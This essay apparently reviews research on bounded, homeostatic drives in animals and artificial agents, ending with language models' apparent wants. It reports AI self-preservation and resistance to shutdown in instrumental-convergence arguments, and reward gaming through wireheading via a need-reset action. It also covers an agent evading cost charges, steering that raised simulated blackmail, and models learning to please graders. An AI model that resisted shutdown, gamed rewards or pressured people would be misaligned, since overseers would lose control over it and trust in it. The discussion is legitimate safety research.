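But it doesn't follow that the agent should *maximise* its control. Control takes resources, just as storage does, and at some point another option will take more than its added safety is worth. Christov-Moore and colleagues motivate the idea by an agent's need to control whatever affects its homeostasis, but the standard measure counts every reachable state equally, whether or not it affects homeostasis. A television with 1,000 channels offers about 10 bits of empowerment, but switching between them doesn't help the viewer survive. An agent that wanted to survive would do better to seek control over the things that affect its survival.

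They also cite work on a related motive, in which simulated agents seek as much variety as possible in their future actions and states. These agents went straight to food when their energy was low and explored otherwise, so a bounded need and an open-ended motive can work together. In another simulation, an agent gave up some of its own freedom so that its pet could move around more. The agent did this when its representation of the world included the pet's states. It remains unclear whether an agent would include them without a designer's help.

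The search for control may lead an agent to care for other agents, as Christov-Moore and colleagues expect, or to come into conflict with them. The outcome depends partly on how much the others threaten its options, most obviously by being able to switch it off.

### Why a bounded goal may not limit an agent

Many people who work on AI safety expect conflict between AI agents and humans. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent only has to want something it has not yet achieved for this conflict to arise, since being shut down or redirected would make success less likely. The agent does not have to want power for its own sake.

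A program that has to keep a greenhouse at 20°C has a bounded goal, because no temperature is better than 20°C. But a spare heater would make the program more likely to succeed, and so would a generator, money for repairs, and a way to prevent anyone from switching the program off. Each precaution may help very little, but it is still worth taking if its downsides are even smaller. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers some support for the idea that money, energy and computing power are useful for almost any goal, but acknowledges that the argument requires quite a bit of idealisation.

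*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that makes part of the argument more exact. Suppose a patient agent can end up permanently in one of five states. One is shutdown, one lies along a path to the left, and three lie along a path to the right. If each state is equally likely to be the one the agent values most, the agent has a three-in-five chance of going right and a one-in-five chance of choosing shutdown. In this sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open.

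The theorem applies to most reward functions, but designers do not choose them at random. Avoiding shutdown is also very different from taking power away from people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that an agent would take power if it considered this necessary for preventing shutdown, but the theorem does not show that it would consider this necessary. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them together. For example, the greenhouse program might also have a strong goal of obeying its owner.

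Whether an agent with bounded needs prefers to keep running can depend on how its designer treats the time after shutdown. Take an agent with Keramati and Gutkin's reward whose drive is its distance from a set point. It starts at the set point, then alternates between drifting one unit away and correcting the error. Its rewards are −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on, which total about −0.53 with a discount factor of 0.9. If all rewards stop at shutdown, shutting down is worth 0, so the agent would prefer to shut down. But if the variable keeps drifting by one unit per step after shutdown, and the designer counts this drift in the reward, shutting down is worth −10, so the agent would prefer to keep running.

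The greenhouse program is in the second position, because the greenhouse will go cold without it unless someone else takes over. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their mortal agents might also resist shutdown. An agent whose only goal is to avoid its own simulated hunger, and which receives no further penalties once it is off, may have no reason to resist, but it might switch itself off when it should be working.

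### Set points that move

In the storage and greenhouse examples, the need stays the same while the agent tries to make sure it will be met. A need can also grow. Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, propose that cocaine quickly raises an internal variable, probably the level of dopamine in the striatum, and that this rise is rewarding if the variable is below its set point. In their model, each dose also raises the set point slightly, and abstinence slowly lowers it again.

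The theory explains an experiment in which rats could press a lever for cocaine. Rats with one hour of access a day took a low, stable amount. Rats with six hours took more and more, until they were taking 200% more than the other group.

A simplified calculation shows why the hours of access matter. Suppose the set point rises by 7 units for each hour with access to the drug and falls by 1 for each hour without it, but never below its original level.

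- With one hour a day, it rises by 7 and then has 23 hours to recover, so it returns to its original level.
- With three hours, it rises by 21 and falls by 21, so it stays wherever it was.
- With six hours, it rises by 42 and falls by only 18, a gain of 24 every day.

Keramati and colleagues' simulations also had a critical duration of three hours. The researchers predict that three hours a day would maintain an escalation that had already happened but would not start one. Their simulated rats had not fully recovered after five weeks of restricted access. A higher set point also takes more cocaine to maintain, because the body removes more of the drug per hour when it contains more.

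Keramati and colleagues give even this moving set point an upper bound, because biological variables cannot increase forever. A programmer who copied the set point would have to add the bound deliberately.

*The dark side of emotion* describes a related view of addiction, in which repeated use weakens the brain's reward system and activates its stress systems. The person then takes the drug partly to escape feeling bad. The gap between how life feels and how it ought to feel can therefore widen because normal life feels worse, as well as because the target has risen.

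A moved set point is not the only explanation of drug tolerance, which can also depend on where the drug is given. *Understanding negative feedback and classical conditioning of autonomic responses in physiological regulation* (Ramsay and Woods, 2026) describes an experiment in which rats received increasing doses of heroin, always in the same surroundings. A very large dose then killed 32.4% of the rats that received it in the usual place, 64.3% of those that received it somewhere else, and 96.4% of rats that had never had heroin.

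The rats lost about half of their protection in the new place, whereas a higher set point alone should have protected them equally well there. This suggests that the familiar surroundings had been triggering a learned response against the drug, like the cue that made the other rats warm themselves. The remaining protection may reflect a changed set point or some other lasting adaptation. These deaths were from heroin, so they don't rule out a moving set point as the reason rats take more cocaine.

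Learned correction can also overshoot. *Concentration-related metabolic rate and behavioral thermoregulatory adaptations to serial administrations* reports that nitrous oxide cools rats at first. After several sessions their temperature stays normal, and after more sessions they overheat while breathing the gas. This does not fit easily with Keramati and Gutkin's account of the alcohol experiment, because an agent that is too hot should learn to warm itself less.

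Sterling extends the idea of growing needs from drugs to ordinary consumption. The brain releases a pulse of dopamine when something turns out better than predicted. He thinks modern life has removed many small surprises, such as finding food or gradually mastering a difficult skill, so getting more of something becomes the main surprise left. A person who expects a burger then needs a bigger one to get the pulse. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* similarly argues that the search for better-than-predicted rewards leads to overconsumption.

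This could explain why people never seem to have enough, but only if they are seeking surprise. The Atari program was not, since it kept pursuing points after it could predict them. Sterling cites higher obesity in countries with greater inequality, where he thinks many people have few other sources of reward. That is weak evidence, because unequal countries differ from others in many ways that affect what people eat.

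### Limits that a machine might not have

Spoilage limits how much people can store, but they have partly escaped this limit by using money, which does not rot. A program could hold money too. It might also accumulate computing power, although chips wear out and become obsolete, and electricity is expensive to store in large amounts.

Fatigue is a more important difference, because it makes each further hour of work harder than the last. In the storage example with common long shortages, it was worth storing 31 days of food when each day's food took 1 unit of effort to store. If the first day's food takes 1 unit, the second takes 2, the third takes 3, and so on, only 9 days of food are worth storing. A program does not get tired, and renting its hundredth server may cost no more than renting its first.

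A short life also makes some precautions pointless. A device that costs $50 and prevents an average loss of $1 per year is a bad investment for someone with 30 years to live, ignoring any benefit to their heirs, but a good one for a machine expected to run for a century. Christov-Moore and colleagues observe that a completely disembodied agent could, at least hypothetically, act indefinitely. Its designer could shorten its planning horizon by making it discount the future more steeply or ignore everything after a set date, but this would also make it worse at long projects.

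Competing needs also limit how far people pursue any one goal. Someone who wants to get rich still has to sleep and eat, and probably wants to see friends. Sterling says that wild animals with enough food find other activities. An AI with a single goal has nothing else to do, which supports Pihlakas's case for giving it several. But a person can do only a few things at once, while a program that can run many copies of itself could pursue all its goals at the same time. Its goals would then compete for hardware and money, and getting more of both would ease the competition.

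Designers could restore some of these limits by charging an agent for electricity, storage and running time. This works only if the agent cannot avoid the charges. People cannot decide to stop getting tired, but a capable program might find a way around the charges, as the paperclip maker did when it ran a copy of itself without the dislike of effort.

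## What happens when artificial agents are given simulated needs

An agent that can avoid paying for electricity might also find a way to satisfy a need without doing what the need was meant to make it do. Researchers can look for this by giving reinforcement learners simulated needs and seeing what they learn. Simulated agents have balanced several needs fairly well, but they helped each other only when the designer made one agent's condition affect another's. When agents had an action that reset their needs, it stopped almost all of them from learning their task.

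### Balancing several needs

An engineer can give an agent one learner for all its needs or a separate learner for each. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using a small grid world with a different resource in each corner. One agent learned from a single reward, calculated from all four needs using Keramati and Gutkin's definition of drive. The other had four learners, each with a reward for one need. Each learner scored every possible move, and the agent usually made the move with the highest total score.

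The agent with four learners reached its set points sooner than the agent with one and needed almost no random exploration. This may be because whenever one learner leads the agent to its own resource, the other three discover new places. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one internal variable at 20, although its set point was 5. Only the agent with four learners kept its other variables steady. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, the later journal version, reports advantages for separate learners in various environments.

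Some of the difference may come from the reward formula. In the single-learner agent, an unmet need lowers the reward for meeting the others. Reducing another deviation from 2 to 1 would normally earn a reward of 3, but it earns only about 0.03 when one variable is stuck 15 units from its set point. The rewards of separate learners do not affect one another, so the same improvement still earns 3.

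In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024), Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues trained simulated four-legged animals to walk to food and balance two nutrients. They then limited each animal to a single food with a fixed ratio of the two nutrients, as biologists do with real animals. An animal on an unbalanced diet has to eat too much of one nutrient, too little of the other, or do both to a lesser degree. The simulated animals reproduced all three patterns of compromise seen in locusts.

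The animals had the same reward formula but different metabolisms. For example, some could use a surplus of one nutrient to make up for a shortage of the other, and they ate until the total was about right, whatever the mix. A body can therefore change an agent's tradeoffs even if its reward formula stays the same. But the researchers also moved the animals from one eating pattern towards another by giving one nutrient more weight in the drive, without changing the metabolism. So at least some of these tradeoffs can come from either the body or the reward.

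### Seeing a partner's hunger and sharing it

Capuchin monkeys will sometimes share food through a mesh with a monkey that has none. Yoshida and Man (2025) built a simple version of this situation in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. One agent, the possessor, has food, and the other, the partner, can only wait. Each has either high or low energy. At every step, high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, and it stays low until the agent eats. The possessor can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass food, which restores the partner's. The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

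The possessor's reward is again the fall in its drive, multiplied by a constant β. Drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3 when it is low. In some versions, the possessor's drive also includes half of the partner's:

$$D=D_{\text{possessor}}+0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

Yoshida and Man call seeing the partner's state "cognitive empathy" and having one's own drive depend on that state "affective empathy". They trained possessors with neither kind, each kind alone, or both.

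| Version | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's drive affects its own | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, without knowing when the partner needed it |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food more often when the partner had low energy |

The pattern follows from the expected rewards. If we ignore β, a possessor with high energy that passes food instead of eating it has a 10% chance of losing about 3, an average loss of 0.3. If the drives are coupled, feeding a hungry partner brings a reward of about 1.5, which outweighs that loss. If they are not coupled, passing food brings no reward, even when the possessor sees that the partner is hungry.

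Yoshida and Man again found that only agents with coupled drives learned to help when they tested two larger worlds. In the first, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. In the second, both agents moved around an open field, and an agent whose energy fell too low could not move until its partner fed it.

These agents could directly read their partner's true energy level, which animals cannot do. In a further experiment, each agent's energy produced an outward "expression", a set of five numbers, by a rule that both agents shared. The possessor learned a decoder that worked out its own energy from its own expression, then applied it to the partner's expression. When coupled agents did this in the corridor, both agents survived for more than 2,000 steps on average, compared with about 350 when agents only perceived the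 partner's state. Coupled agents with an untrained decoder still lasted more than 1,000 steps, a result Yoshida and Man cannot explain.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, got similar results from a hand-built agent that plans but does not learn. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal switched off the coupling or gave the agent false information about its partner's energy. Coupling was not always enough to make the agent help. When moving and staying alive used little energy, the agent helped even if its partner's distress counted only a quarter as much as its own. When these used more energy, it never helped within the time available, even if its partner's distress counted equally.

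Sanyal argues that coupling an agent's distress to its partner's is different from giving the agent a bonus for its partner's welfare, because the partner's distress affects the agent's own regulation first. The difference seems small, because the agent's score includes a penalty for its distress, which is its own shortfall plus a multiple of its partner's. In Yoshida and Man's version, coupling is mathematically equivalent to rewarding the agent for half of its partner's relief.

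Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that vulnerable agents have a reason to look after one another because they may need one another's help. The open field partly tests this, since accidents sometimes left an agent unable to move. Agents without coupling still did not learn to help, but this is weak evidence against the argument because each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than a ten-thousandth of its full value. The episode also ended if either agent ran out of energy, but this gave each agent little reason to keep the other alive, because an agent whose only reward is relief gains little from a longer life.

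In both studies, an agent could escape its partner's distress only by helping. People who are upset by someone's suffering can help or look away. An agent that could switch off the coupling might learn to do that instead of helping.

### Resetting the need

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this kind of shortcut on an agent's own needs. In the main task, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it sees only a small area in front of it. The reward for reaching the goal is nearly 1 if the agent is quick and 0.1 if it uses all 640 steps.

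The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick up the key, and to open the door. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step, up to 1. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up the key or opening the door removes the corresponding need. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, which is 0.75 at the start, and reward is the fall in drive. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so no agent can get more than 0.75 in one episode by relieving its needs.

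Some agents could also use an action that set all three needs to zero. Resetting on the first step gives the full reward of 0.75. Each later reset only recovers the reward the agent has lost as its needs grew.

Metoyer trained each agent for two million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that adjusts the policy directly. The runs differed in how fast the needs grew and in whether the program rescaled its learning signal within each batch of experience. A run counted as solved if the agent's success rate was at least 90% by the end of training.

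| Task | Growth of needs per step | Signal rescaled | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Key and door | 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Key and door | 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Key and door | 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Key, door and ball | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

On the first task, agents that could reset their needs solved 2 of 80 runs, while agents that could not solved 71 of 80. In one of these settings, agents with no needs solved 11 of 20 runs, agents that had to satisfy their needs solved all 20, and agents that could reset their needs solved 1.

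This is a form of wireheading, but the agents' choices were close to random rather than fixed on the reset. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would reset its needs on 14% of steps. Under the four settings for the first task, the agents did so on 6%, 10%, 27% and 19%. They usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door, and they wandered for almost the full 640 steps with their needs close to zero.

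### Why this was a failure of learning

An agent that never reaches the goal can get a total reward of at most 0.75, no matter how often it resets its needs. An agent that resets its needs once and then reaches the goal in 17 more steps gets 0.75 for the reset and about 0.82 for the goal after discounting, minus a little because its needs grow on the way.

Metoyer checked this by finding and replaying the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts per task. Where a reset was available, the best solutions Metoyer tried used it once or twice, still reached the goal, and earned a return of at least 1.46 on every layout. The trained agents earned about 0.7, so they were doing badly even by the standard of their own reward.

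A better learner should do the task under this reward, though it would probably still reset its needs once or twice. This partly supports Pihlakas and others who favour bounded objectives. The bound removed any good reason to abandon the task but did not ensure that an ordinary learner would find the better policy. Metoyer's calculations assume that the agent can see the whole layout, so they do not identify the best policy for an agent with a limited view.

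Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random would reset its needs about 91 times in a full episode, so it would already collect most of the available relief. The remaining differences in reward depend mostly on when the agent presses the reset, and they may obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. All but one of the 80 agents did reach the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps of training, but most never learned to return to it.

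Charging the agent for each reset solved the problem. Metoyer tried this on the first task with slowly growing needs and a rescaled signal.

| Charge per reset | Runs solved | Typical share of steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

The penalty of 0.1 per reset, which Metoyer calls modest, is small for an agent that resets its needs once, but an agent that resets them 91 times would lose 9.1, about twelve times the total relief it could get. Random behaviour therefore incurs a large penalty, which may be why the agents stopped behaving randomly. Even with this penalty, they learned more slowly than agents that had no reset.

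Agents without a reset could also get stuck. When needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents kept picking up the key and dropping it, which kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum. At a slightly faster growth rate, agents that did this lost a total of 1.3 to 1.5 from their needs. This behavior looks a little like a compulsion, because the agent keeps relieving one need while neglecting everything else. It did not last in the second task, where every agent without a reset learned the solution.

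Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses were not supported. Two of these were that agents would keep resetting their needs and fail the task at a charge of 0.1, and that the habit of picking up and dropping the key would carry over to the second task. Metoyer also expected this habit to form before agents found the goal, but starting them near the goal early in training did not reduce it. The collapse in the second task was worse than expected, with no successes in 20 runs when Metoyer had predicted 6. These failed predictions are a good reason not to extend the results confidently to other learners.

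### False relief in a body

In animals, the brain's signal of a need is separate from the need itself, which is why saccharin can reward a hungry rat without feeding it. Similarly, a painkiller can make a broken ankle bearable, but walking on it still worsens the injury.

Suppose an agent starts with 100 units of energy and uses one per step. A drug returns its hunger reading to zero without adding any energy. If the agent takes the drug every ten steps, it never senses a shortage of more than ten units, but it runs out of energy at step 100.

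In Metoyer's agents, a need was only a reading, with no bodily shortage behind it. When an agent set the reading to zero, the relief was false only from the designer's point of view, because the needs were meant to lead the agent to the key and the door, and the reset let it skip both.

A real shortage probably would not have taught the agents to avoid the reset by itself. They were already losing half of the reward they could have had, and they did not learn from that. Harm that arrived hundreds of steps later would have been even harder to connect to the reset, whereas the charge arrived immediately.

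Engineers have met the same problem in a real robot. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot whose motors overheat and shut down long before its battery is empty. Heat builds up too slowly for a reinforcement learner to trace it back to particular steps. The researchers therefore based the reward on the temperature the motors would eventually reach if they kept working in the same way. This predicted temperature changes within a single stride. Carrying 5 kg, the robot had previously shut down after 19 minutes, but with the new policy it walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out.

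In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, taste serves as an early signal because it comes before digestion. A drive is useful to a learner partly because it comes before the harm it warns of. But an early signal can also more easily mislead the learner, since it depends on something other than the harm itself.

Natural selection can act on harm that comes too late for an individual to learn from. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) simulates agents whose reward weights start at random values close to zero and evolve through births and deaths. A prey animal's chance of dying rises steeply when its energy falls below a certain level. If such a population had access to a drug that relieved hunger without providing energy, animals that found it very rewarding would tend to die before they had many offspring. Metoyer's agents did not evolve, so selection could not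 have removed those that found a reset rewarding.

### Is a need without consequences a need?

Metoyer's three needs affect the agent's reward, and the agent can observe them, but they have no other effect. An agent whose needs are all at their maximum can see and move as well as before. In other experiments, unmet needs have further effects on the agent.

| Experiment | What happens if the need goes unmet |
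|---|---|
| Metoyer, key and door | The agent loses reward |
| Yoshida and colleagues, two nutrients | The agent loses reward and eventually dies |
| Yoshida and Man, open field | The agent loses reward, then cannot move, then dies |
| Laurencon and colleagues, muscle fatigue | The agent cannot run, then cannot walk |
| Ségas and colleagues, robot | The motors shut down |

A need can also change what an agent notices, as a full bladder does for a person. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects survival in simulated foragers. Foragers that sensed their most urgent need most accurately survived 41% of trials, those that sensed all their needs equally well survived 20%, and those that sensed their least urgent need most accurately survived even less often. The agents used active inference,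 so the benefit did not come from a reward.

If a need is something an agent must have to keep working, Metoyer's agents have no needs. They are disembodied learners that receive rewards modeled on needs, and the three needs are better described as hints about how to solve the task. In one test, agents whose needs never grew back learned about as quickly as agents whose needs did, so the benefit seems to have come from the one-time rewards for the key and the door.

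By contrast, Ségas and colleagues' robot has to keep its motors cool, but its policy receives no temperature reading. An animal usually has both the need and a signal of it, though false relief can stop the signal while the need remains.

A functionalist could reply that Metoyer's simulated needs are just incomplete, and that adding weakness, distraction and death would make them real enough. That may be right about behaviour, but in Yoshida and Man's experiments, consequences of this kind did not make agents care for each other. Only coupled agents helped, and they did so in all three worlds. Yoshida and Man describe their agents as vulnerable, but this is true only in the open field. In the other two worlds, a hungry possessor can get food as easily as a full one until the episode ends.

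Even researchers who use physical robots sometimes simulate the robots' needs to avoid real consequences. *Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018) describes a robot that had to keep its charge and temperature within limits while it did another task. Both were simulated, because letting a real battery run out might have destroyed the data.

The simulated worlds in these studies are all very simple. Yoshida and Man's largest network had only 64 units in each layer, and Metoyer ran every experiment on one desktop-class computer. Both studies used PPO, and Metoyer did not vary the setting that rewards an agent for acting randomly. That setting could matter a great deal, because the failed policies were almost random. Metoyer's reset was also always available, whereas the reward in a real system might be harder to reach.

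The designers also chose the needs. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) argues that almost all earlier studies of artificial survival used handwritten reward functions, which do not guarantee that an agent will learn to survive. Evolving the rewards removes only some of the designer's influence. In the predator and prey simulations, evolution set the weights on eating, moving and meeting other animals, but the researchers had already chosen these as the things an animal could find rewarding.

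## What language models have in place of bodily needs

Metoyer, Yoshida and others who built simulated agents had to decide which needs to give them. Developers of language models usually specify none, yet a chatbot may write that it enjoys a puzzle or would rather not help with a fraud. These apparent wants come mainly from text written by people and from training by reward.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous number of documents, most of them written by people with bodies. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) points out that predicting what people write often requires working out how they feel, since a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Developers then train the model to answer as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. They cannot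 specify what this character should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. The paper, which comes from the AI company Anthropic, mentions an earlier version of the company's Claude model that claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Training by reward comes after the first stage. A person or an automatic grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A grader that checks code normally gives a correct program the same score no matter how many correct programs the model has already written. At this stage the model is a fixed-reward learner, so any satiation in its wants probably comes from the text used in the first stage.

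### What text can carry

Text contains a great deal about how drives work. A model can learn from it that a tenth doughnut is unappealing and that thirsty people will give up more for water. It can also apply this knowledge to characters, so if a conversation mentions that a character has just eaten, the model can have that character turn down dessert.

Text cannot create a bodily deficit in a language model. The model does not run low on food as it works, so hunger affects its answers only if something in the conversation brings hunger up. Text may also describe some of what people feel inaccurately.

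*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compared 511 people with three models among the most advanced in June 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The people and the models rated photographs for beauty and arousal (how stirred up the picture made them), and reported their emotions and where in the body they felt something.

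The models' beauty ratings were about 1.3 points too high on a nine-point scale, but their average was still closer to the average person's rating than a typical individual's was. The models also matched people on most emotions, linking beauty with joy and ugliness with disgust. They matched people much less well on bodily sensations. People reported more sensation in the upper abdomen when a picture was beautiful, while many of the models' reports linked beauty with less sensation in the hands and feet. People linked arousal with sensation in the lower abdomen, while the models linked it with sensation in almost the whole body.

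Abe and colleagues suggest that people find internal sensations hard to put into words, so even a huge amount of text may describe them poorly. They also note that one of Anthropic's published training principles favours answers that do not imply having a body. That principle cannot explain the results for the other two companies' models, though their training may have had a similar effect. The methods also differed, with people clicking on a picture of a body and the models giving a number for each of seven body parts. The comparison is therefore only suggestive, but it fits the idea that text conveys people's values better than it conveys what their bodies are doing.

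### One need, then two

Pihlakas, who argues for giving AI several bounded goals, has also tested whether language models can pursue such goals from a written description. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave four text-only tasks to two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did each task ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received the current numbers, its separate rewards for each goal and the full history of the run, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

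| Task | What the model should do | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest a resource that regrows | Take a steady amount and leave enough to regrow | Claude took too much, and GPT took too little |
| Keep one level near its target | Add when it is low, wait when it is high | Both mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent levels near their targets | Do the same for each | Both sometimes drove one level far above its target or neglected one |
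| Build up two totals with diminishing returns | Divide ten units a step fairly evenly | Both tended to put everything into one total |

In the task with one level, the level also changes at random by between −5 and +3 at each step. The model earns a point for each unit it adds, but if the level is more than 10 units from the target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of that distance. At 30 units too high, it loses 300 points per step, far more than the few points it earns by adding more.

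The task with two levels uses the same kind of reward. In one run, GPT-4o mini held both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was more than 200 units too high. In another run, the second level ended almost 11,000 units too high, which reduced the reward by about 110,000 points per step.

The models still went wrong on the fourth task when instructed to balance the two totals, though the instruction helped. In one such run, GPT-4o mini put all ten units into the second total from the sixth step onwards. By the last step, those units earned about 0.9 points but would have earned about 7.7 in the first total. The penalty for imbalance had by then reached 489 points per step.

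Pihlakas and Kuriakose looked for failures by hand and did not report failure rates, so their results are better evidence of how the models fail than of how often. Both models date from 2024, and the February 2026 revision of the paper adds no newer ones, so current models may well do better.

### Maximising, or copying?

The models in these runs appear to be maximising one thing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may have given them a tendency to maximise when the right action is unclear. Alternatively, they suggest, the models may have been copying their own earlier moves. Language models are very good at continuing patterns, and the history of a run is a long list of the model's own answers.

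The printed runs seem to me to fit copying better than maximising. In the run that ended almost 11,000 units too high, GPT-4o mini added 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and its additions kept rising, with a few interruptions, to 325 by the end. In the run where it neglected one total, its additions to the other rose one unit at a time from 5 to 10, then stayed there because 10 was the limit. In the run that ended more than 200 units too high, its additions near the end fell one unit at a time from 10 to 3, which a maximiser would have no reason to do.

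Copying could also explain why levels run away upwards rather than downwards. A model can count up forever, but if it counts down it soon reaches zero, which looks like sensible restraint. Maximising may still have contributed, because the reward included a point for every unit added.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by hiding the model's earlier answers, since it needs only the current levels to choose a good move. If the levels then stopped running away, copying would be the likely cause. The models would then seem less like paperclip maximisers, but it would still be unsafe to leave them in charge of any system with a set point.

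### Representing an emotion and having one

The models in *BioBlue* could read their levels and describe the targets, but the levels did not necessarily control what the models did. The same distinction applies to emotions, since a novelist can describe a character's panic in detail without panicking.

To find out how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues had it write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the network's internal activity over the stories about it, then subtracted the average across emotions to get a characteristic pattern, or vector. The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, for example, the vector for terror was more active if the dose was life-threatening.

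The vectors also affect Claude's choices. The researchers had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, such as formatting tables or helping someone defraud elderly people, and ranked the activities with Elo scores, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that was chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time. The "hostile" vector lowered scores by 303 points.

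This is good evidence that the representations affect the model's behavior. But the researchers added each vector at the words describing one option, which is more like making a dish smell better than making the diner hungry. Hunger changes the value of every food and lasts until the person eats. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the network's activity. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or next few words, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or someone in a story. The model can still use earlier parts of the conversation, so it could keep track of a mood without keeping any one pattern active the whole time.

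In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that emotions must reorganise how a system works, though they do not think emotions require a body. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to flee. They acknowledge that strengthening Claude's "desperate" vector and suppressing its "calm" one raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%. But they see this as a change in what the model produces, and argue that its processing has a fixed structure in which attention cannot narrow. That conclusion seems premature, because although the network goes through the same sequence of operations for each word, its activity determines which earlier words it draws on. Researchers could measure whether desperation narrows this selection.

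Regulation also requires the system to act to change its own state, as people do when they take painkillers for a headache. In *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Williams (2026) reviewed three recent studies of emotion, pleasure and welfare in language models and found that none of them tested for such actions. The closest was an experiment by Ren and colleagues, who gave models a way to end conversations. Models used it more in the kinds of conversation they tended to report as making them less happy, though the link was much stronger in some models than in others. As Williams points out, models may have learned that certain topics are inappropriate, which could explain both the reports and the exits.

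*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that models already have states that work like welfare and affect how safe they are. One of its proposed tests is to fine-tune a model so that its apparent welfare shifts, then give it and the original the same conversation history. If the two still behave differently, the difference comes from the model and not just the conversation. This is a sensible test, but it could be detecting a fixed temperament. To establish something like a need, researchers would also have to show that the state rises and falls with what happens to the model, and that the model acts to correct it.

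### Points against pain

A drive should also change what an agent will give up. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3 and to get as many points as possible. Each number was worth that many points, but choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain" with a stated intensity from 1 to 10.

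Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the three points when the pain was mild and gave up a point when it was severe. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every intensity. In another version, choosing 2 brought pleasure. GPT-4o switched to 2 when the pleasure was intense enough, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet always took the points.

These choices resemble those of an animal that puts up with some cold for better food, but nothing in the game hurts, and a person choosing for a fictional character could answer the same way. Keeling and colleagues conclude only that some models may represent in detail how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people. Even this knowledge was inconsistent. When the researchers described the pain in words, Command R+ gave up points to avoid intense pain but went back to taking them when the pain was "excruciating".

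Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain and pleasure with outcomes that could happen to a model, such as deletion, shutdown, a loss of computing power or free time. They tested eight models on six outcomes, for a total of 48 combinations. They detected no tradeoff in 26 of these, and the choices formed a coherent pattern in only five (a percentage elsewhere in the paper implies four). This is weak evidence that the models do not care about deletion, because a choice in a word game does not delete anything, and a model that ignored the threat may have understood that.

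Neither experiment changed the player's condition, so neither could show satiation. A researcher could test for it by offering a model the same pleasure twenty times in one conversation and seeing whether the model gave up fewer points for it each time. A model that had learned from text how people tire of things might well do so. The researcher could then give the model unrelated work in the same conversation and check whether its appetite for the pleasure returned, as hunger would.

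### Wanting a good score

Training by reward can produce a drive that has little basis in human appetites, which is the drive to satisfy the grader. A model that learns to do this will score well in almost any training task. The drive is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves identically to one that follows its developers, as long as the grader and the developers agree.

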